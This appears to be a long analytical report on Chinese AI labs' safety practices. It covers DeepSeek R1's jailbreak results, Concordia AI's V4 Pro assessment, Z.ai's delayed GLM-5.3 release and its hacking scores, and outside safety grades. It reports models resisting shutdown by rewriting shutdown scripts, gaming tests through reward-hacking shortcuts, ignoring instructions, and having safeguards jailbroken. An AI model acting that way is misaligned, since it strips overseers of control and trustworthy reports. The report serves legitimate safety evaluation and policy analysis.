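For the last test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak prompts and combined them at random with its own questions:

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Jailbreaks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
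| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreaks, more than twice the rate of any other model. This result agrees with Cisco's test and supports critics who say R1's refusals are weak. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing it.

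It did not give that result much prominence. The revised preprint includes a statement that R1's built-in safety is "generally at a moderate level" and comparable to GPT-4o. That description is fair for direct questions, although the version of GPT-4o was eight months older than R1. With jailbreaks, R1's rate of unsafe answers was almost three times GPT-4o's. OpenAI's filters may have helped GPT-4o, so the comparison is a little unfair to R1, but the statement does not mention the gap.

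DeepSeek also concluded that open-source models have more trouble with jailbreaks than closed ones, because people who run them locally have no filter. The table only weakly supports this. Qwen2.5 72B, also an open-weight model, had a 29.7% rate of unsafe answers, close to those of GPT-4o and Claude, though Qwen's result may include a filter too. Openness also cannot explain why R1 did so much worse than V3, which has the same underlying model and gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreaks without a filter.

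V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them must come from what DeepSeek did after building it, or from the reasoning that R1 writes out. DeepSeek's figures therefore lend some support to Cisco's suggestion that R1's training damaged its safety, but they do not isolate the cause.

The preprint contains a possible explanation. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward for success. Simple rules can check whether a mathematical answer is right, but not whether an answer is well written, so another model has to judge the writing. The model being trained may then learn shortcuts that please the judge without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, DeepSeek used data written by human annotators for such tasks, followed by only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning,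 compared with thousands for the early version trained on rule-checked problems. Simple rules cannot check whether an answer is safe either, so R1 may have had much more practice at solving problems than at refusing bad requests, though DeepSeek does not draw this connection itself.

### What the filter does for a downloader

The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service and is not part of the weights. R1 gives unsafe answers to about 4.3% of the jailbreaks on DeepSeek's service, compared with about 85.9% when people run the downloaded model. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

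DeepSeek advises businesses that offer R1 to their customers to add a similar filter, and it published the full instructions that V3 follows. A company that wants a safe product can use them, because V3 is also free to download. But someone who wants help with a crime will not install a filter. The good results in DeepSeek's tables therefore describe its chatbot, while critics worry about the risk from the published weights.

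In its statement in the revised preprint, DeepSeek also warns that people could use more training to undo the safety protections of a model with public weights. It did not measure how much training this would take or how R1 would behave afterwards, so even the results without the filter do not represent the worst case. By December 2026 DeepSeek's policy treated its own service and the release of weights as separate channels, and 刘 reports that the policy requires a risk assessment for each.

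### What the safety report leaves out

All of DeepSeek's tests measure whether R1 gives answers it should not give, not how much those answers would help someone do harm. The safety report has no test of whether R1 could guide a beginner through making a pathogen or a nerve agent, break into a computer network, or act for long periods without supervision. DeepSeek's own test has 40 questions on cybercrime, one of its 28 subjects, but no separate subject for biological or chemical weapons.

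The omission is odd because, in the same statement, DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It published no figures on how workable they are.

In the safety report, HELM supplied the scores for four of the six public benchmarks, and DeepSeek ran all the other tests. The report mentions no outsider who tested R1 before its release. Other organisations, including Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory, did some testing after the model was public.

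Press reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks internally, without publishing the results, remain unconfirmed. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) mentions "proprietary testing methods", but this almost certainly means DeepSeek's own set of questions, which the supplement describes in full. If DeepSeek did run such tests on R1, it had little reason to hide the results, since even Anthropic had found no materially new national security risks in the model. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek had no such results that it thought worth publishing.

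### How scientists received the paper

Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent". He argued that unless companies routinely share most of this information, it is very hard to judge whether their models are dangerous. The R1 paper supports his argument, because without the supplement outsiders would not know that V3 resists jailbreaks much better than R1, a useful clue to what went wrong.

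Sun said that peer review helps verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other firms should have their models reviewed too. Nature made a similar argument the day after the paper appeared in an unsigned editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), subtitled "why peer review is good for AI models". Nature and Hugging Face both stand to gain if more companies submit papers and publish weights, but that does not make their argument wrong.

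Security Boulevard exaggerated when it described DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. The R1 paper seems to be the first main paper on a major model to go through peer review, but safety fills only a small part of it.

The sharpest criticism came from a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author, a researcher in AI governance, described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* The researcher admired the technical work but objected to how little DeepSeek disclosed about its data. According to the researcher, DeepSeek says in the main text only that the data came from the internet. The supplement lists how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they infringed copyright.

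The commentator called DeepSeek's safety evaluation thorough but "all static testing", which cannot detect what malicious users will invent. Taken literally, this is unfair, since DeepSeek tested R1 against more than two thousand jailbreaks, but it fixed those prompts in advance. An actual attacker sees a refusal, changes the prompt and tries again, as Cisco's program did. This matters most for the filter, whose 4.3% unsafe rate was measured on prompts that did not adapt to it. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

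The commentator also complained that the paper never discusses who is responsible if the model produces harmful content. DeepSeek advises developers to add their own filters, which suggests that it expects them to take much of the responsibility. This is reasonable for a business that runs R1 for its customers, but it leaves nobody responsible when an individual downloads the model and misuses it.

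The commentary also questioned the review process and recommended independent audits and interdisciplinary ethics reviews. Nature's reviewers could make DeepSeek report more about R1, but they couldn't influence its release because it had already happened. For peer review to inform a release decision, a company would have to hold the model back for months, which it is unlikely to do in a close race. An outside test that takes weeks would be easier to fit in before release.

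### DeepSeek's safety reporting in 2026

DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI for such a test, published on 26 November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and the two companies agreed the payment in advance so that it did not depend on them. It is still not ideal for a customer to pay for its own assessment, but these terms remove the most obvious ways of influencing it.

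The assessment covers most of what the R1 paper left out. It tests cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compares V4 Pro with its April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. In all five areas, Concordia AI found V4 Pro less capable of harm than the best proprietary model and the best open-weight one. V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not complete an attack on a live target on its own. It scored higher than human experts on some biology benchmarks, and may help people solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA sequences.

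V4 Pro's weaknesses are much like R1's. Its safety had improved substantially since the April version, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails, which are protections outside the model like R1's filter, restored between 18 and 47 points. In DeepSeek's test of R1, the filter had cut unsafe answers by more than 80 percentage points. The models and scoring differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the suspicion that R1's filter looked so strong partly because DeepSeek's jailbreaks did not adapt.

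Concordia AI also reported a problem that DeepSeek had not tested for in R1. V4 Pro rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. These rates are hard to interpret because the model often showed signs of recognising the test, and it might behave better or worse in real use. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that a Chinese AI safety group found DeepSeek's latest model able to disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. That group may have been Concordia AI, so the two reports may not be independent evidence.

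In some test tasks, V4 Pro also took shortcuts, searching for the answers directly or exploiting flaws in the testing environment instead of solving the problem. This resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek described as a training problem in the R1 preprint, where its concern was that a model might trick another model that was grading its answers. An agent with access to tools can tamper with the test itself. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts and recommended continuing to monitor the tendency.

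The assessment has two gaps that matter for an open-weight model. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's interface and did not retrain it to remove its refusals, although in the same month Concordia AI and Z.ai recommended that kind of worst-case test before a developer publishes weights. Brian Tse was an author of both documents. The report also came out after the model, so the public had no results at release. If "0813" in the model's name refers to 13 August, as it appears to, the delay was more than three months, compared with eight months for DeepSeek's R1.

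DeepSeek published its risk policy a week after the assessment. The policy creates an ethics committee of at least seven people from management and teams including security, legal, models and product, with outside experts invited when necessary. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee must approve the release of weights for any model in the two higher risk tiers. Most committee members would therefore work for the company that benefits from the release.

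V4 Pro would probably not have reached the committee. Concordia AI rated it less capable than the best open-weight model in every area, which would put it in the policy's lowest tier. The policy recognises that a model's tendencies matter as well as its abilities, and distinguishes being able to deceive from being inclined to, but its tiers depend on ability alone. A model of modest ability that resists being shut down would stay in the lowest tier, and DeepSeek's own safety assessment would be the only check before its release.

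## Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai delayed a release for safety reasons four months before DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had grown faster than it expected. It held back the weights until 28 August to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

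### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. All of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer takes an existing model and has it practise tasks and learn from the results. Z.ai published the scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the description that accompanies the weights. Three of the tests concern hacking:

- CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must find a security flaw in a program's code and confirm it.
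- ExploitBench has 41 tasks and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, or exploit.
- ExploitGym has 869 attack tasks, and the score is the number completed within a budget of two or six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
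| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Headlines focused on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored higher than the American models. Its lead over Fable 5 was ten or eleven tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which is a tie. DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 was also close, at 83.3. The bigger change was in exploitation, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, though it was still well behind the American models.

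Z.ai tested its own model, so outside checks matter, and they have mostly agreed with its results. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. The American scores on ExploitGym need more caution because, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, Z.ai did not list them among its own measurements, and it adjusted the time budgets for how fast each model generates text.

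Z.ai called GLM-5.3's hacking skill "emergent", which is only partly right. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how quickly the model learned to turn flaws into attacks. That was a foreseeable risk of the training, and a company with a published threshold for hacking skill would have had a reason to measure it during training.

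The model also found flaws in software that people use. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. Axios described more than 1,000 as critical and high, which is more severe than Z.ai's rating.

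### What happened in the two weeks

Z.ai planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widen access through its own service, and finally publish the weights.

In the first stage of the release, Z.ai withheld the weights but sold access to the model. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models, wrote on launch day in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that the model was already available in Z.ai's coding plan. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the subscription at $18 to $168 a month. Other press reports described access as limited to trusted partners. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai reserved only the most sensitive functions for partners, since it told Baptista and Chen that those functions would be open only to verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

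Z.ai said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, including its written reasoning, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company said it designed these measures to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching security and authorised testing.

The testers are harder to identify. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in the hunt for vulnerabilities, which took place before the launch. Some of these organisations may also have tested the model during the delay, but there is no public evidence that they did.

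Z.ai did not publish what the testers found. Its model card describes in detail how it ran the capability tests, including the software version and the websites the model could reach. But the card has no safety results, no account of what Z.ai changed during the delay, and no threshold that the model had to stay below. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, concluded that outsiders could not judge what the company had achieved in those two weeks.

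The timetable is also a reason for doubt. Before the evaluation was finished, Z.ai announced when it would publish the weights. Its statement promised publication once the evaluation was complete and mentioned no result that would prevent it. If Z.ai would publish the weights regardless of the results, the evaluation could still improve the model's safeguards, but it couldn't inform the decision to publish.

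noze reports that Z.ai released the delayed weights on 25 August, three days early, while KIberblick gives the date as 28 August. The later date is more likely, because Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of models, had its versions ready from the 28th. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model more than 94,000 times.

### The clause for very large companies

The licence lets anyone use, alter and sell GLM-5.3, with one exception. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months and it sells access to the model in a way that gives customers real control over inputs, settings or training data. This requirement does not apply to products that use the model for a particular feature, or to businesses that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else.

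The review requirement has a plausible safety reason. The largest cloud companies could offer GLM-5.3 to millions of customers, so it matters whether they screen requests. But Z.ai alone decides the scope and method of the review, which gives it power over the companies best placed to undercut its own service. Smaller hosting businesses need no review, and a criminal who downloads the weights will ignore the licence.

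### What hardening could achieve

Of the protections Z.ai described, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The request screening, monitoring and trusted access programme all run on Z.ai's servers. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model after publication.

Two weeks of hardening could still have helped. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more reliably, which stops people who do not know how to get around refusals. It could also have used the time to get software flaws fixed before attackers had the model, but two weeks is very short for this. Security researchers commonly give a software maker around 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

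A month after the release, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor, and it compared a model that runs without a provider's filters with models that have them. But attackers face the same choice, so the comparison is fair for judging risk. The result shows that the hardened model was still easy to misuse, but not that Z.ai's hardening was useless, because Anthropic gave no figure for the model before the delay.

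Outside tests also suggest the danger was real. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading closed ones. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which was the main focus of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

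Hardware only slightly limits who can run the model. KIberblick calculated that even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could run a moderately compressed one. It argued that someone with that equipment could have bought access to a commercial model instead, so the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. This argument underrates a provider's ability to close a customer's account when it notices an attack, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

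### Earlier releases and American practice

Z.ai had announced no safety delay for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2, though it did offer GLM-5.2 through its own paid service before publishing the weights. On 14 June, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) found the model in the coding plan but no weights to download, and CAISI dates the open release to 16 June. The August gap between paid service and weights differed from this one in its length and in the reason Z.ai gave.

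On 27 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters compared with the full model's 753 billion, without announcing a safety delay. It had first offered Flash anonymously as Ox Alpha. The weights came under the MIT licence, which has no security review clause. By 2 September, according to noze, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model. If Flash has much of the full model's hacking skill, holding back the larger model did less to limit the spread of that skill than it appeared to.

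OpenAI and Anthropic place more lasting restrictions on their models with the strongest hacking skills, which organisations must register to use. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but limits Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted organisations. Some reports attribute the Fable 5 scores in Z.ai's table to Mythos 5. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, went only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By their account, this early access gave defenders a lead of about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, and Z.ai's delay added two weeks.

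The American approach also has drawbacks. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because safeguards on the leading American models had blocked its requests. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too, not just the customers chosen by a few closed providers. This is a serious argument for publishing the weights, and Hugging Face's experience supports it, but it does little to explain why two weeks was the right delay.

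### A cost accepted, or an advertisement

On the favourable reading, Z.ai gave up a commercial advantage by delaying the weights. Lambert argued in Interconnects that Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones largely because they release models within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend months on testing. A two-week delay takes up a large share of a lead that might last only a month or two. Some users, including Lambert, also want to run models through other companies' services, and they had to wait for the weights.

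However, the delay may have cost Z.ai little. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* attributes 86% of Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 to its open platform and cloud business, where customers pay Z.ai to run models for them. During the delay, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it from Z.ai, so the company may even have gained sales. This resembles the case of Alder, the invented developer that sells access for ten weeks before releasing the weights. A company indifferent to safety could have accepted the same delay without much regret, so the delay is a weak costly signal.

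The delay also advertised the model's quality, because Z.ai built the launch around a warning that GLM-5.3 was too capable to release immediately. On the same day, Z.ai introduced OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and announced an "Open Source Shield" programme for auditing open-source projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie describing the model as "ready for cyber defense". Baptista and Chen noticed that the company's language about expanding access responsibly echoed Project Glasswing.

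The timing is also consistent with Z.ai answering its critics. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presented GLM-5.2 as lowering the barrier for malicious hackers. It reported that two security evaluations put the model on a par with leading American ones at finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks. After that coverage, Z.ai had good reason to show care with a stronger model.

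None of this rules out real concern inside Z.ai. The company could have published the weights on 14 August, as Chinese developers usually do, and few people would have been surprised. Instead it said publicly that its model was dangerous, which invited the American alarm that followed. The delay probably served both purposes. The main reason to doubt that the delay shows care is that Z.ai published nothing about the tests it was meant to allow.

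American coverage divided along similar lines. Axios described American laboratories as slowing down over security risks while Chinese ones forged ahead, although its story was about a Chinese delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) gave as much space to the benefits, quoting Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, who expected the model's low cost to help defensive security. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would significantly accelerate the threat. OpenAI sold a competing product, and its own agents had just carried out the Hugging Face attack.

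Lambert had a different objection to the safeguards. He credited Z.ai with doing some of the right things, but thought this type of safety "barely matters when true open-weights are coming", whether from Z.ai or another company. He wanted governments or industry coalitions to prepare software for their arrival. His argument is persuasive about the long run, but it goes too far if it means that no single release matters. AISI, the British institute, measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models. Defenders can use that time, and developers' decisions about publishing weights help determine how long it lasts.

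*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated. It cited a joint test in July by American and British government evaluators, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on a target, the most severe outcome, in all 41 of ExploitBench's tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, succeeded in 20 on average. But GLM-5.3 scored far above Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so the July result offers limited reassurance about it.

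### Moonshot and ByteDance

According to Concordia AI's newsletters, in 2026 Moonshot limited how far its Kimi models will help with cyber offence, and ByteDance set up a new safety department.

Moonshot's limits are the closer parallel to Z.ai's delay. CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, so Moonshot had reason to worry about its model. Moonshot had not signed the Chinese industry pledge or the Seoul commitments, so it was not carrying out a promise made in either. But it publishes its weights, and limits on what Kimi will do have the same problem as Z.ai's refusals. If Wagner is right that Z.ai's delay was the first of its kind, Moonshot had not publicly held back Kimi K3's weights for safety.

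ByteDance may have set up its department partly because of the industry pledge, which its cloud business signed in December 2024 and which calls for specialised safety teams. This is a guess, and the department came long after the signing. Its value will depend on whether it can delay a product, and there is no publicly known case of it doing so yet.

So far, Z.ai's delay is the only one of these steps that visibly changed when a model's weights came out, and it followed no published rule. DeepSeek's December policy would have been stricter. Because GLM-5.3 was better at exploitation than Kimi K3, the policy would at least have required further analysis and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee. GLM-5.3 also matched the best American models at finding flaws. If the committee considered that the global frontier, DeepSeek would also have needed documented evidence that the model was safely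 below its red lines. Z.ai has published no equivalent requirement for its next model.

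## Outside grades and tests of Chinese developers' safety

Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek ran most of the tests in its R1 safety report itself. Companies that choose their own tests and decide when to publish the results are hard to compare. Three organisations have tried to assess Chinese and Western developers on a common scale. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, CAISI tests their models, and Concordia AI tracks how the risk from models changes over time.

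### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. In the fourth edition, from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests of the current flagship model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check them.
- Current Harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
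- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the published rules for handling severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

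The institute's staff collect public documents, benchmark scores and press reports on each company, along with the company's answers to a 35-question survey. They send this material to a panel of outside experts. The seven panelists in 2026 included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The experts give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, against an absolute standard. The institute converts the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' points in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

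The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, so a domain grade is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. The averaging also gives some topics surprising influence. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so if the experts weighted all four equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's total score, compared with a sixth for the whole of Risk Assessment.

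The greater weakness is that the index relies on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Chinese companies disclose very little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers had published safety results specific to the model for only 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. The count averages 95 models per company, so most were probably minor versions that few people would expect to have a full safety report. But nine is a small number even if only one release in ten warranted a report. The companies may have run tests privately, but the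 index can't give credit for those.

Axios pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers on the panel share its concerns. Their views probably lower every company's grades, but there is no obvious reason they would lower Chinese companies' grades more than American companies'.

### The scores

The table gives the overall scores in the last three editions. An asterisk means the company answered that edition's survey, and F marks a failing grade.

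| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67* | 2.66* |
| OpenAI | 2.10* | 2.31* | 2.28* |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08* | 2.01* |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32* |
| xAI | 1.23* | 1.17* | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 (F)* | 1.12* | 0.88* |
| Alibaba | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | | | 0.33 (F) |

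In July 2025 both Chinese companies failed and all five American ones passed. A year later three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. No company scored above a C+ in any of the three editions.

Chinese scores rose in the December 2025 edition. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and Z.ai 0.50, while no American company gained more than 0.32. DeepSeek had published the R1 paper with its safety report in September, which may have impressed the reviewers. Its grades rose from F to D in Risk Assessment and from F to C- in Information Sharing. But the panel had also changed. The Future of Life Institute added two reviewers for that edition, one of them Yi Zeng, and the reviewers commended practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Some of the gain may therefore come from the panel's better understanding of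 China.

In 2026, DeepSeek lost most of its gain when its Risk Assessment grade fell back to F. That domain covers a company's current flagship model, so a detailed report on R1 would count for less once newer models had replaced it. If this is the reason, the R1 paper was a one-off disclosure.

The 2026 grades also leave out the most recent steps by Chinese companies. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights and DeepSeek published its risk policy. DeepSeek's policy might not be graded at all. The company had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies in April, so the institute kept it in for only "one additional iteration". However, DeepSeek released V4 soon after that choice.

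### Does the index penalise reliance on regulation?

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulates advanced AI and so relies less on companies governing themselves. A Chinese company that follows the law carefully but publishes no policies would then score badly without being any less safe.

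The objection can be tested by looking at the domains separately. These are the 2026 grades for six of the nine companies:

| Domain | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current Harms | B- | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
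| Governance and Accountability | B | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Information Sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

The objection looks right for Current Harms, the category that depends most on how models behave and least on company policy. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher there than Meta, xAI and Mistral. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. They also marked down American companies for documented incidents, such as the sexual images that xAI's Grok produced, and for lawsuits over suicides. But incidents in the United States may be better documented, because families can sue and journalists can report on the cases.

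The objection explains only about a quarter of the index's gap between Anthropic and Z.ai. Averaging the letter grades for all six domains, and counting each F as zero, puts Anthropic about 2.0 points ahead. Leaving out the three domains about companies' own rules and openness (Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing) reduces the lead to about 1.5. On the remaining three domains, Z.ai is roughly level with Meta and ahead of xAI.

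The objection is weakest on the risks behind the charge of recklessness. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. According to the 2026 summary for Risk Assessment, no binding national regulation or standard explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or defines how to assess them. As the registration rules showed, Chinese law mostly requires tests of political content, discrimination and consumer harms, so a company can't rely on regulation to cover bioweapons if the regulator hasn't asked about them.

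By 2026 regulation was helping the Chinese companies' grades. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". One criticism was that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". This seems fair for a company that says it is trying to build artificial general intelligence, since its own engineers will usually notice a new danger before a ministry does.

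Mistral made a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers because it gives little credit for letting customers build their own safety controls. Any such penalty is hard to separate from the effect of nationality, because four of the five lowest-scoring companies in 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, are known for publishing weights, and three of those four are Chinese. Since Mistral is French, its low score suggests that openness, or the practices that go with it, may explain some of the Chinese companies' low scores.

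### The American retreat from promises to pause

In 2026 the reviewers were harshest about the promises to pause that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel worried that if every developer may relax its rules when a competitor has laxer ones, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

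The grades barely reflected this. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, tiers of risk and outside reviews. A company can therefore improve its grade by describing its rules more fully while loosening its commitments. Much of the Western lead over China in this domain comes from documentation, and the index gives much less reason to think that American companies are more willing to stop than Chinese ones.

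In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute found that these offers depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company promised to go first. American companies can therefore say that the conditions have not been met as long as no Chinese developer has a stopping rule that outsiders can verify. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes some way towards such a rule, but its conditions are about releasing weights.

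### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI tests the models themselves, so a company can't improve its results by publishing better documents. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 told it to evaluate frontier models from China, and it has published several such evaluations:

| Date | Chinese models | American models used for comparison | Safety and security results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Jailbreaks, hijacking, political narratives |
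| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Political censorship only |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude | Refusals on hacking and biology, jailbreaks, hijacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with Britain's AISI | The leading American closed models | Whether safeguards stopped it from attacking |

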